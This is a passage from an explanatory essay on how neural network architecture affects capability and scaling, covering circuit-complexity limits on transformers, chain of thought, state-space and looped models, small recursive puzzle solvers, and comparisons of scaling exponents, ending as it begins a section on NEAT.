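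The five-ball problem probably lies outside TC⁰. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that it is as hard as any problem in NC¹, a class whose circuits have two-input gates and a depth that grows with the logarithm of the input's length. If TC⁰ contained the five-ball problem, it would contain all of NC¹. Most theorists think it doesn't, but nobody has proved this. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) lists as an open question whether TC⁰ contains even every problem in P, the class of problems that ordinary computers can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The claim that the five-ball problem can't be solved in one pass therefore rests on a conjecture, whereas it has been proved that a perceptron can't compute XOR.

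The bound also applies only to exact answers on sufficiently long inputs, and the length required can be very large. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) showed that 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough to track n swaps, where the brackets mean rounding up, so 32 layers can handle 64 swaps and 80 layers can handle 262,144. (The paper gives 107 and 440,000 because it leaves out the rounding.) Kolaitis and Sengupta mention 256,000 tokens as an example of a real model's maximum input, so an 80-layer network could in principle track swaps across all of it in one pass.

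Trained networks follow the same pattern. Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers on 100 million sequences of rearrangements and recorded the longest sequence each could track with at least 95 percent accuracy. Their fitted line gives about 23 rearrangements for a 6-layer network and about 310 for a 24-layer network. Doubling the width of the 6-layer network added only about seven rearrangements. If that trend continued, the 6-layer network would need a width of roughly 700 trillion to match the 24-layer network, whose width was 512.

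The limit comes from the parallel processing that makes transformers practical to train. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that any architecture as easy to run in parallel will have similar limits, which they call the parallelism tradeoff. If they are right, architecture search won't remove the limit unless it finds a design that gives up some parallelism.

### Writing out the steps

The TC⁰ bound applies to a single pass, but a language model makes a new pass for each token it writes, and a chain of thought lets each pass build on the earlier ones. The model can therefore do more sequential work with the same layers and weights.

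For the five balls, the model can write down the whole arrangement after each swap. Each step then depends only on the previous arrangement and the next swap, which gives 120 × 10 = 1,200 possible cases. A small network can learn these, and n written steps are enough for n swaps.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, proved similar results for evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations. They used arithmetic that wraps around at a prime number, as a clock does at 12, to keep the numbers from growing. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, a transformer of fixed depth that answers directly must grow faster than any fixed power of the problem's length. One that writes out its working needs only five layers for the arithmetic and four for the equations, with a fixed width.

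Architecture still matters. Feng and colleagues also proved that a recurrent network of constant size can't produce the same worked solutions. It has to store everything it needs in a fixed-size memory, while a transformer can look back at the problem and every earlier line of its solution.

How much a chain of thought adds depends on its length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out most of the limits in this table in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, and Li and colleagues tightened the limit for a logarithmic number of steps.

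| Written steps for an input of length n | What a fixed-depth transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| In proportion to log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| In proportion to n | All problems that need only a fixed amount of memory, including the five balls, and some harder ones |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

Chains of logarithmic length add little because few of them are possible. If each step writes one of two symbols, log₂ n steps allow only n different chains, and a circuit can check them all at once. The more positive results assume a slightly idealized transformer, in which attention divides its weight equally among the best-matching positions and each layer can choose which of its inputs to normalize.

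No fixed growth rate for chain length is enough for every solvable problem. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that once a chain is at least as long as the input, a slightly longer one can solve problems that it can't. For example, on inputs of length n, chains of n^1.01 steps can solve some problems that chains of n steps can't. The proof doesn't need the conjecture about TC⁰, because it builds on an established theorem that ordinary computers can solve more problems when they have more time.

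Chain of thought largely defeats the argument that fixed depth rules out general reasoning. A fixed transformer that writes enough steps can in principle solve any problem in P, which covers most of what people would call practical computation. The remaining difficulty is the amount of computation, since each step needs another pass through the network and adds to the text that later steps must read. If frontier models are still within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth, as OpenAI's chief scientist says, their much longer reasoning probably comes mostly from writing more steps.

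### Models with a running memory

State-space models seem to avoid the problem because they read a text in order and update a memory at each token. The basic update is

hᵢ = Aᵢhᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢxᵢ

Here xᵢ is the current input, hᵢ is the memory after reading it, and the matrices Aᵢ and Bᵢ control what the model keeps in memory and what it adds. But Merrill and colleagues proved that two popular designs, S4 and Mamba, also fall within TC⁰ when their numbers have O(log n) bits.

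In S4, the matrix A is the same at every step. In Mamba it can change with the input, but it is diagonal, so it only scales each number in the memory separately. Scaling a number by 2 and then by 3 gives the same result as scaling it by 3 and then by 2, so a parallel circuit can multiply all the factors at once. That makes these models fast to train, but updating the memory step by step gives them no extra power to compute sequentially. Simple forms of linear attention have the same weakness, because they only add each token's contribution to a running total.

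An ordinary recurrent network applies a non-linear function at every update, so a circuit can't collapse the steps in this way. One recurrent layer can track the five balls for any number of swaps. But training has to work through the sequence in order, as with LSTMs.

Merrill and colleagues make a smaller change that also works, letting each token determine a full matrix instead of a diagonal one. A swap of positions 1 and 3 then becomes a matrix that exchanges the first and third entries of the memory. Multiplying these matrices in the right order tracks the balls, and a computer can still combine them in pairs, in about log₂ n rounds.

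The experiments matched the theory. Single-layer recurrent networks and the modified state-space model learned to track long sequences of rearrangements, while transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew. S4 and Mamba generally needed no more layers than the transformers. The paper leaves open whether the modified design works for large language models.

Gated DeltaNet, the linear-attention layer in Qwen3.5, falls outside these proofs because the matrix that multiplies its memory at each step isn't diagonal. Apart from the gate, that matrix is I − βkkᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and k is a key of length 1. If β is 2 and k points along the difference between positions 1 and 3, the matrix swaps those two entries. But the usual design keeps β between 0 and 1, so a single step can erase an entry but can't swap two. A small change to the permitted range of β can therefore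 matter more than whether a model has a running memory.

### Looped networks

A looped transformer repeats a block of layers within a single pass. The full vectors at every position carry over from one repetition to the next, without having to be turned into tokens as in a chain of thought, so the model can combine many pairs of swaps at once.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a looped transformer can track the five balls through n swaps by repeating a block of eight layers ⌈log₂ n⌉ times and then running nine final layers. For 1,024 swaps, it repeats the block ten times and runs 89 layers in total, but stores the weights of only 17. The chain-of-thought method would write 1,024 arrangements. A similar looped network can determine whether any route connects two points in a graph, a problem that also probably lies outside TC⁰.

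The loop avoids the bound only if the number of repetitions grows with the input. If designers fix the number at eight, for example, the network is equivalent to a deeper ordinary transformer that reuses its weights, so the same bound applies. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) similarly argues that repeating layers adds power but doesn't let a model track a changing situation indefinitely.

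A loop whose number of repetitions grows only logarithmically with the length of the input probably can't solve the hardest problems in P, such as working out the output of an arbitrary logic circuit. These problems may need a number of repetitions closer to the length of the input, which would remove much of the loop's speed advantage over written steps.

Looping also saves weights, which isn't always helpful. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that looped and ordinary transformers with the same depth of computation do about equally well on reasoning tasks, but that the looped ones are much worse at memorizing. This makes sense because an ordinary network has more weights in which to store facts. (Looping can also affect how fast loss falls with scale, which is a separate question.)

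### What training teaches

Like the universal approximation theorem, these proofs concern only whether suitable weights exist. Training may not find them, and may instead find weights that work only on inputs like the training examples.

Li and colleagues tested whether written steps help by adding computation or merely by giving the network more to learn from. They trained one group of transformers to write each intermediate arrangement of five objects and read it back. A second group received the same arrangements as extra training targets but couldn't read back its own answers. The first group learned the task, while the second mostly scored about 20 percent, no better than guessing among five numbers. The extra training targets were therefore not enough without the added computation.

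Training can also fail on tasks that the TC⁰ bound doesn't rule out. Merrill and colleagues tested a second set of rearrangements, where order still matters but TC⁰ circuits are known to solve the task. Transformers again needed more layers for longer sequences. Transformers may be unable to express the shortcut that the circuits use, or gradient descent may not find it.

The broadest test of this kind is *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022), by Grégoire Delétang and colleagues. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks problems by the kind of memory they need. The lowest level, regular languages, needs only a fixed amount, which is enough for the five balls. The next level, which includes matching nested brackets, needs a stack, a pile from which a program can take only the top item. Higher levels need memory that a program can read and rewrite more freely.

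Delétang and colleagues trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks with sequences of up to 40 symbols, then tested them on sequences of up to 500. Simple recurrent networks generalized on regular tasks, and LSTMs also generalized on some counting tasks. Only networks with an added stack or memory tape generalized on context-free and context-sensitive tasks. Transformers often failed even on regular tasks, and more training data didn't fix this. One possible reason, from *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022), is that a shallow network can fit the behavior of a step-by-step process over long sequences without carrying out the process.

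These results show that structure affects what a network learns from short examples, but the transformers had to answer without writing out their steps. When Feng and colleagues trained transformers on worked solutions, the networks generalized well to inputs longer than those in training. Networks that answered directly mostly scored below 60 percent. But the worked solutions supplied a useful method as well as more computation, so someone had to know that method beforehand.

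### Small recursive networks on puzzles

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of colored grids that follow the same hidden rule, and the solver must apply that rule to a new grid. In 2025, two small networks that repeat their computation did surprisingly well on these puzzles, which seemed to show that a better architecture could replace a lot of scale.

The first was the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), from the company Sapient Intelligence. According to *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), it has about 27 million weights and two modules of four transformer layers each. The low-level module updates its state at every step. After several steps, the high-level module uses the result to update its own state, which then guides the next round. With three low-level updates for every high-level one, two cycles take eight module updates.

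HRM also has an outer loop. After a full set of cycles, it can produce an answer and then start again from its current internal state. Training scores the answer after each attempt, so the network learns to improve on its earlier work. However, *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) found that once HRM has reached a plausible solution, the remaining attempts are essentially redundant.

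The second network, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), replaces HRM's two modules with a single two-layer network of about 7 million weights. This network repeatedly updates a working state, then uses it to revise the current answer. The table compares the developers' scores for both models with those of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, a large general model, from February 2026.

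| Model | Weights | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27 million | 40% | 5% |
| TRM | 7 million | 45% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | Not public | 96% | 85% |

The small models' scores were competitive when published. OpenAI's o3-mini, for example, had scored about 35 percent on ARC-AGI-1. But large models soon scored far higher, and frontier models are now tested on the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3.

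The models' training also differed. HRM's developers trained it on about 1,000 puzzles, plus many copies made by rotating, flipping and recoloring the grids. The training data included the example pairs from the test puzzles, though not the answers HRM had to produce. A large language model reads those examples in its prompt, without changing its weights. The original HRM also handled only particular kinds of puzzle and, as *CosmicFish-HRM* (2026) points out, couldn't generate text.

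ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, evaluated HRM in August 2025. On puzzles that ARC Prize keeps private, HRM scored 32 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 2 percent on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize then performed ablations, removing or replacing parts of the system to see which ones mattered. Replacing HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer of similar size changed the score by only about five percentage points, even though ARC Prize hadn't tuned the transformer's settings.

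The outer loop mattered much more. One extra attempt raised the score by 13 points, and most of the benefit came from using the loop in training. The altered copies of the puzzles also mattered, although 300 copies of each worked almost as well as 1,000. When ARC Prize trained HRM only on material from the 400 test puzzles, it still scored 31 percent, compared with 41 percent after full training, so most of its success came from learning those particular puzzles rather than from skills picked up on others.

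The ablation is evidence that repeated computation helps, but not that the hierarchy HRM is named for does. It also shows how easily people can credit an architecture with gains that come from the training procedure. Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* reports that Pathway, which developed Dragon Hatchling, tested a successor on ARC-AGI and says it costs up to 11 times less to run than a leading OpenAI model. Even if that is right, it would show that the successor is more efficient on these puzzles, not that it has an ability transformers lack.

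### HRM on ordinary text

In May 2026, the HRM team tested whether its design also works for language. *HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with 1 billion weights, trained on 40 billion unique tokens for about $1,500. The model scored 60.7 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and 84.5 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. These scores were competitive with open models of 2 to 7 billion weights, which were trained with an estimated 96 to 432 times as much compute.

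The design was only one of several changes in HRM-Text. The model was trained only on pairs of instructions and responses, rather than ordinary text, and only errors on the responses counted. It could also attend to later words of an instruction while processing earlier ones, which most language models can't do. Wang and colleagues measured the effects of these changes separately, keeping training compute the same.

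| Network and training method | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, predicting all tokens | 40.6% | 48.4% |
| Transformer, predicting responses only | 47.7% | 69.8% |
| Same, with two-way attention to instructions | 53.2% | 75.1% |
| HRM, with both training changes | 60.7% | 84.5% |

The first three rows use the same transformer with 1 billion weights. On MMLU, the changes in training and attention added 12.6 percentage points, and replacing the transformer with HRM added another 7.6. On GSM8K, the figures were 26.7 and 9.5. The HRM design accounted for the smaller part of the improvement on both tests.

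Spending the same compute on a larger transformer closed some of the gap. Wang and colleagues compared HRM with transformers of 3 billion weights and two other looped designs, the best of which scored 56.7 percent on MMLU. They also found that separate fast and slow modules were more useful for text than ARC Prize's puzzle results suggest. A TRM-style network with 1 billion weights, which used one module for both roles, trained unstably and scored only 67.6 percent on GSM8K, but it also ran fewer repetitions than HRM to keep the compute similar. A version with 0.6 billion weights and as many repetitions as HRM roughly matched it on mathematics but used about twice the compute.

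HRM-Text is therefore evidence that repeated computation can make a small language model more efficient, but it doesn't show that larger transformers can't reach the same scores. GPT-4 had already scored 86 percent on MMLU in 2023. Chen and colleagues also caution that the unusual training data makes it hard to tell how much looping contributed to HRM-Text's results relative to other open models. Some of that data was synthetic, and if other language models wrote it, the $1,500 leaves out the cost of training and running them.

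## Whether architecture changes how fast models improve with scale

HRM-Text did well for its size, but a design that saves compute in a small model may save more, less or none in a large one. The effect at scale depends on whether the design changes the scaling law's coefficient, which gives a constant advantage, or its exponent, which gives an advantage that grows with compute.

### How a compute multiplier grows

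Suppose two architectures have the same floor. The older one has coefficient A₁ and exponent g₁, and the newer one has coefficient A₂ and a larger exponent, g₂. They reach the same loss when

A₁·C₁^(−g₁) = A₂·C₂^(−g₂)

where C₁ and C₂ are the amounts of compute they use. Solving for C₂ gives a constant times C₁^(g₁/g₂). The multiplier is C₁/C₂, so it grows in proportion to

C₁^(1 − g₁/g₂)

If the exponents are 0.16 and 0.17 and the two architectures are equally good at 10²⁰ FLOP, the power is 1 − 0.16/0.17, or about 0.059. At 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 100,000 times as much compute, the multiplier is 100,000^0.059, or about 2, so the newer architecture needs about half as much compute as the older one to perform equally well.

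This advantage has no upper limit, but it grows slowly. It would reach tenfold only at 10³⁷ FLOP, a trillion times the larger budget in the example. It is also hard to detect in small experiments, because the multiplier grows by a factor of only 1.3 between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOP.

A larger scaling exponent doesn't make an architecture necessary. If both architectures have the same loss floor, the older one can reach any loss the newer one can, but the extra compute it needs grows as the target loss falls.

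### Evidence that the exponent stays the same

Early experiments suggested that the details of a transformer hardly mattered. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion weights, not counting the tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers. When they kept the number of weights fixed, the loss varied by only a few percent over a wide range of shapes. A network with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 had a loss within 3 percent of that of a network with 48 layers and a width of 1,600. Only networks with fewer than two layers, or with extreme ratios of depth to width, clearly departed from this pattern.

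Lowering the loss by even a few percent can take much more compute. On the GPT-3 curve, which has an exponent of 0.048, a 3 percent reduction takes nearly 1.9 times the compute. The result is therefore stronger evidence that shape doesn't change the slope of the curve than that it has no effect on the compute needed.

According to Gundlach and colleagues, Joel Hestness and colleagues (2017) and Yamini Bansal and colleagues (2022), who studied machine translation, also found that exponents changed little across architectures or optimizers (the rules that turn errors into changes in the weights). *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports similar results from a later comparison of optimizers, in which all the exponents fell between 0.049 and 0.051. The better optimizers improved performance at a given scale while barely changing how fast it improved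 with scale.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, propose a reason. They argue that the loss of a large, well-trained transformer has the form

L = L₀ + a/D^(1/3) + b/m + c/ℓ

where D is the number of training tokens, m is the width, ℓ is the number of layers and L₀ is the floor. Each of the other terms comes from a general feature of these networks:

- **Training time.** The network's last step converts its outputs into probabilities. As the predictions become more confident, the gradients shrink, and the error from incomplete training falls only as the cube root of training time.
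- **Width.** A network represents far more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts overlap and interfere with each other. Doubling the width halves the interference.
- **Depth.** Most layers make similar small corrections, and their errors average out. Doubling the number of layers halves what is left.

The number of weights, N, is about 12m²ℓ. If width and depth grow together, each grows as the cube root of N, so the error from each falls as N^(−1/3). Compute, C, is about 6ND, and it is best to increase N and D equally, each as the square root of C. Every term then falls as C^(−1/6). On this theory, better data or better layers change a, b and c, but not the exponent.

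The theory would also explain why Kaplan and colleagues found that shape mattered so little. Using coefficients fitted to DeepMind's Chinchilla models, Liu and Gore calculate that the best width is about 64 times the number of layers, but that any ratio from about 20 to 180 raises the distance above the floor by less than 5 percent.

Liu and Gore present this as a hypothesis that needs more testing. It fits three families of models, but in most of the fits they set the exponents in advance and adjusted only the coefficients. These fits show that the data are compatible with the theory, but they don't rule out slightly different exponents. When Liu and Gore let the exponent for training time vary in four models, it came out between 0.31 and 0.37, a range much wider than the gap between 0.16 and 0.17. All three families are ordinary transformers. Liu and Gore predict that mixtures of experts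 and looped networks will change only the coefficients if the same mechanisms still operate, but they don't test this.

Evidence also suggests that exponents depend on the data. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained networks on datasets ranging from simple statistics of word pairs to natural language. The exponent for data fell steadily as the text became more complex. In response to such findings, Liu and Gore say that data may matter more early in training, while the network's predictions are still vague.

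### When the exponent could change

A simple model in *Coupled Scaling* (Wang, 2026) shows how architecture could affect either part of the law. It treats a task as a long list of patterns, ranked by how much error each one removes. Suppose the jth pattern removes error proportional to j^(−1.6). Once a network has learned the top k patterns, the remaining error is roughly proportional to k^(−0.6). If k grows as C^0.25, the error falls as C^(−0.15).

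An architecture that learns twice as many patterns at every budget multiplies the error by 2^(−0.6), or 0.66. This lowers the coefficient but leaves the exponent at 0.15. If k, the number of patterns learned, instead grew as C^0.3, the exponent would rise to 0.18. An architecture therefore raises the exponent only if its proportional lead in patterns learned grows with scale.

Wang describes two cases in which architecture seems to have changed how fast models improve with scale. On artificial languages with a nested structure, convolutional networks improved faster with scale than transformers did. Networks that predict the forces between atoms also had better scaling exponents when their design included the symmetries of physics. In both cases the architecture matched the structure of one kind of problem, so the results are weaker evidence about a system meant to do everything.

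An early study of language models, *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022), compared ten architectures and found that the best one changed with scale. Two power laws with the same floor and the same exponent can never cross, so at least some of these curves must have differed in more than their coefficients, unless uneven tuning caused the reversals. In either case, an architecture's lead at one size is weak evidence that it will lead at the next.

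### The gap between LSTMs and transformers

The largest measured difference in language is the one between LSTMs and transformers, where the LSTM's deficit grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the target loss fell. Gundlach and colleagues fitted these exponents:

| Network | Exponent |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 |
| Transformer with early-style parts | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 |

By the formula above, each thousandfold increase in compute widens the gap between the LSTM and the modern transformer about sevenfold.

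The early-style transformer left out later improvements to four components: the non-linear function in the feedforward layers, the normalization, the method of marking each token's position, and the learning-rate schedule. Gundlach and colleagues regard 0.089 and 0.093 as nearly identical and conclude that these improvements changed only the coefficient. On that reading, the change in how fast models improve with scale came from replacing recurrence with attention, not from the later refinements.

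The LSTM may have been at a disadvantage for reasons other than its structure. Gundlach and colleagues tuned its learning rate separately and checked that one layer worked better than two. But they trained it by passing errors back through only 32 tokens at a time, while the transformer could attend across all 128. They also found very little earlier work on scaling LSTMs, whereas researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers.

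The historical record doesn't settle whether architecture changes how fast models improve with scale. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months. Its preferred formula held fixed the exponents that set how fast loss falls with scale, and it explained about 91 percent of the variation in data held back from the fit. Formulas with different or changing exponents explained between 88 and 91 percent, so the data give little basis for choosing between them.

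According to Gundlach and colleagues, the estimate implies a total efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold, but they could account for less than 100-fold in small models. If exponents changed, much of the missing gain appears only with large amounts of compute, and some of the progress that seems to come from a series of new ideas came from applying more compute to an old one.

### Mixtures of experts

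Researchers disagree about whether the advantage of mixtures of experts over ordinary transformers grows with scale. According to Chen and colleagues, Jakub Krajewski and colleagues (2024) fitted scaling laws in which the advantage grows with the training budget, and grows further if designers also adjust how finely they divide the experts. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments of their own on this, but judged from the literature that the advantage was a constant factor of about two. Liu and Gore's theory also implies a constant factor.

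Wang's survey describes a newer experiment by Shaowen Wang and colleagues (2026), who looped the middle layers of a mixture of experts, running them twice, and compared it with an unlooped version. The two were closely matched in compute per token, number of weights and memory for past tokens, and the looped version improved faster with scale. But the loop may not explain all of the difference, because the networks also differed in width, number of experts and attention settings. The data and architecture are also proprietary. Since both networks were mixtures of experts, the experiment can't show whether the experts themselves change the exponent.

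### Networks that grow during training

Chen and colleagues make the most carefully controlled case for a changed exponent within the transformer family. Their network has an opening, a middle and a closing group of layers. It starts training with two copies of the middle group, each with its own weights. At some point between halfway and four-fifths of the way through, they duplicate both copies, so the network has four middle groups, and all four then train separately. The largest network they trained grew from 35 layers to 53, and from 5 billion weights to 7.4 billion. (They count an attention layer and its feedforward layer as one.)

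They also added what they call a boundary operator. Before each middle group and the closing group, it rescales the network's running state to a standard size and adds back the opening group's output. This takes almost no extra computation.

The table shows how much more compute a standard transformer needed to match each variant.

| Variant | At 10¹⁸ FLOP | At 10²⁰ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Deeper, narrower shape | 1.08× | 1.08× |
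| Boundary operator only | 1.12× | 1.25× |
| Two middle groups with boundary operator | 1.19× | 1.34× |
| The same, growing to four during training | 1.30× | 1.55× |

The gain from changing the shape stayed constant as compute increased, while the gains from the other variants grew. Growth raised the fitted exponent from 0.1113 for the standard transformer to 0.1168. On a second collection of web text, it raised the exponent from 0.1095 to 0.1146, a similar increase. Sharing one set of weights among the middle groups, as in a looped network, was worse by a roughly constant factor of about 1.15 but kept most of the benefit of growth.

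Chen and colleagues think the standard transformer wastes a larger share of its depth as it gets bigger. Each layer adds its output to a running total. That total grows with depth, so later layers have less and less effect on it. Rescaling the total restores their effect. Adding layers during training addresses a different kind of waste. Networks learn simple patterns first, so when a network is deep from the start, much of the computation early in training goes to layers it can't yet use.

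One of their controls supports the first part of this explanation. When they increased only the width and kept the depth fixed, the boundary operator's advantage stayed constant instead of growing, as it should if the advantage comes from using extra layers.

Growth is only partly a matter of architecture, since it changes when layers are added, and the finished network could have trained at full depth from the start. The boundary operator changes the network itself, and on its own it had a smaller effect. Neither required an automated search, and a supporter of scaling could describe both as minor repairs to the transformer.

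### From small runs to large ones

The LSTM experiments used models with at most 29 million weights, and the largest of Chen and colleagues' main runs used about 10²⁰ FLOP. The training runs that matter most for general capability use at least 100,000 times as much compute.

Chen and colleagues tested their forecast by training the 7.4-billion-weight network with 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, eight times the largest budget used in the fits. Its loss was 0.03 lower than predicted. Using the curves from the second collection of text, they estimated the multiplier at 1.8 for that budget and projected 2.7 for 10²⁵ FLOP. But they didn't train a standard transformer at the larger size, so even the 1.8 depends on extending the standard transformer's curve.

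Small errors in the exponents would change the projection a lot. Chen and colleagues report standard errors below 0.001. If both exponents on the first collection of text were wrong by 0.001 in opposite directions, the multiplier, which is 1.55 at 10²⁰ FLOP, could be anywhere from about 2.2 to 3.2 at 10²⁵ FLOP. The LSTM figures are even more sensitive. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold by 2023, counting the switch from LSTMs to transformers and later improvements. Changing the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25 percent, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP, gave estimates from 485-fold to 35,860-fold.

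Long extrapolations of a single curve can be accurate. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* notes that OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of code from models that used at most one ten-thousandth of its compute. But even a forecast accurate to within 1 percent can be too rough to show which of two similar architectures will perform better.

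An early advantage can also disappear. Chen and colleagues tried a looped variant in which the middle group grew with scale but the opening and closing groups did not. It fell behind the standard transformer at the largest budgets, while the version that scaled all three groups together kept its lead.

#### Tuning

Uneven tuning can create or hide a difference in exponents. Chen and colleagues tuned each architecture separately at a small size, then worked out how its learning rate should change as it grew. When they instead gave the network with the boundary operator the standard transformer's settings, its lead in loss at the small size shrank from 0.022 to 0.014 and no longer grew with scale. By contrast, keeping the learning rate the same at every size exaggerated the gains of the other architectures, because it hurt the standard transformer most.

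Researchers haven't agreed on how large a difference in exponents must be to count as real. Gundlach and colleagues treat 0.093 and 0.089 as practically equal, although the first is 4.5 percent larger. Chen and colleagues treat 0.1168 and 0.1113, a difference of 4.9 percent, as a real improvement. The second claim has better support because the runs were larger and the tuning more thorough. But if the first gap were also real, the modern transformer's advantage over the early-style one would more than double between 10¹⁷ and 10²⁵ FLOP, and the later refinements wouldn't be constant factors.

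#### Counting weights

The way researchers count weights can also distort a slope. Kaplan and colleagues left out the tables that convert tokens to and from lists of numbers, which makes small models look much smaller than they are. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) shows that these tables hold 93.5 percent of the weights in a model with 5.2 million, but only about 8 percent in one with 902 million.

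This was one reason Kaplan and colleagues recommended increasing model size in proportion to C^0.73, where C is compute. Later work put the exponent near 0.5. If compute grows 100,000-fold, the first rule makes the model about 4,500 times larger and the second about 320 times larger. These exponents describe model size rather than loss, but the difference shows how far wrong a rule drawn from small runs can go.

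#### The loss floor

Published exponents differ partly because some researchers subtract a floor from the loss and others don't. With a floor of 1.69, the Chinchilla curve has an exponent of 0.154. Around a loss of 2.5, only about a third of the loss is above that floor, so the same curve plotted without subtracting the floor has a slope of about 0.05. That is close to the exponents from studies that assumed no floor.

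Estimates of the floor for web text run from about 1.7 to 2.0. Gundlach and colleagues found that varying the assumed floor from 1.6 to 2.2 changed their exponents relatively little. Chen and colleagues fitted a floor to the standard transformer and used it for every variant. Their multipliers up to 10²⁰ FLOP were interpolated between actual runs, so they depend much less on the choice of floor than the projections to larger budgets do.

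Fitting the curves with a shared floor assumes that every architecture would eventually reach the same loss, so the fits can't show that one of them has a lower limit. They can measure how much a better architecture saves but not whether it is necessary.

### What a fair comparison requires

Wang and colleagues set up *ArchSpace*, a public platform for comparing architectures, to remove several of these problems. A proposed architecture and its baseline must use the same training data, tokenizer and test data. Contributors train both at five budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP and compare the fitted curves, rather than the results at one size. They also publish their failed trials.

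How much tuning contributors do depends on what they can afford:

| Option | What the new architecture gets |
|---|---|
| Cheapest | The baseline's model size, amount of data, learning rate and batch size |
| Middle | Its own search over model size and amount of data |
| Most thorough | Its own search over learning rate and batch size as well |

Reusing the baseline's settings for a new architecture takes the least compute, but it favors the baseline. It might have hidden the boundary operator's growing advantage, which disappeared when Chen and colleagues reused the standard transformer's settings. Wang and colleagues recommend reusing settings only for designs similar to the baseline, but researchers can't be sure beforehand whether a small change in structure will need different ones.

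Wang and colleagues tested their method on the two hybrid baselines, Qwen3.5 and OLMo3. Their laws predicted the loss to within 0.5 percent at up to about ten times the largest fitted budget. That is very accurate for forecasting loss, but less so for measuring the effect of architecture. Between the two larger OLMo3 runs, the loss fell by 4.8 percent while compute rose 3.3-fold. At that rate, an error of 0.5 percent in the loss corresponds to about 12 percent of the compute, enough to hide many small improvements.

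Promising designs then go through a longer test, in which a model with 1 billion weights trains on 150 billion tokens and then on 10 billion more from long documents. Contributors compare only finished runs. In the tests of Qwen3.5, runs with a low learning rate were ahead for much of training, but a run with a higher rate overtook them when the schedule lowered its rate at the end.

Thorough tuning takes a lot of compute. Finding good settings for the longer Qwen3.5 test used about 1.6 × 10²² FLOP, roughly eleven times as much as a single run with those settings. A university team with only enough compute for one run may therefore have to evaluate its new architecture with somebody else's settings.

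### Whether lower loss means more general capability

All these multipliers measure loss, which is only loosely linked to capability. Among eleven Qwen3.5 runs that differed only in learning rate and batch size, the run with the lowest loss scored 27.9 on a broad set of tests, while a run with slightly higher loss had the highest score, 28.0. The 0.1-point difference could easily be chance, so this result mostly shows that loss can't be used to rank models this close together.

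Further training on long documents had a much bigger effect. It raised the same Qwen3.5 model's score from 27.9 to 46.3 with only about 7 percent more tokens and no change to the architecture. The model improved greatly at school mathematics and multiple-choice questions, but became slightly worse at some tests of general knowledge and sentence completion.

Models with similar average loss can also differ widely in how well they handle long inputs. Before the training on long documents, OLMo3's loss was only 2 percent higher than Qwen3.5's, but on tests with inputs of about 64,000 tokens it scored 2.7 and Qwen3.5 scored 17.5. After that training, OLMo3 scored 36.1 and Qwen3.5 scored 57.0. OLMo3 used settings tuned for Qwen3.5 and somewhat less compute, so its architecture may not be the cause of its lower scores.

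Chen and colleagues found that capability mostly followed loss across 58 models and eight architectures. They scored the models on CORE, whose 22 tasks include reading comprehension, common sense and simple algorithms. The 7.4-billion-weight network matched the CORE score of a version of GPT-3 that had used about 19 times as much compute. But the two were trained on different data, and the change in architecture and growth accounts for a factor of only roughly 2.5 to 3.5 on Chen and colleagues' own curves.

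Networks that grew during training gave somewhat better answers than their loss predicted. The gains were uneven, but large on several reading tests and on a task about matching nested brackets. Tay and colleagues had also found that depth affected task performance more than it affected loss. A standard transformer with enough extra compute to match a deeper network's loss might therefore still do worse on problems that take many steps. If so, the compute multiplier would understate the deeper architecture's advantage.

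## Networks whose topology was evolved

People designed every architecture in those scaling comparisons. In an older line of research, an evolutionary program builds the network, starting with almost no structure. The best-known program, NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), which Stanley and Miikkulainen used to evolve XOR networks, evolves topology and weights together. On small control problems this has sometimes worked better than evolving the weights alone, but it has not scaled to networks anywhere near the size of a language model.

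### How NEAT changes a network

NEAT describes each network with a genome, which is a list of its units and connections. Each connection's entry, called a gene, records the two units it joins, its weight, whether it is on or off, and a serial number called an innovation number.

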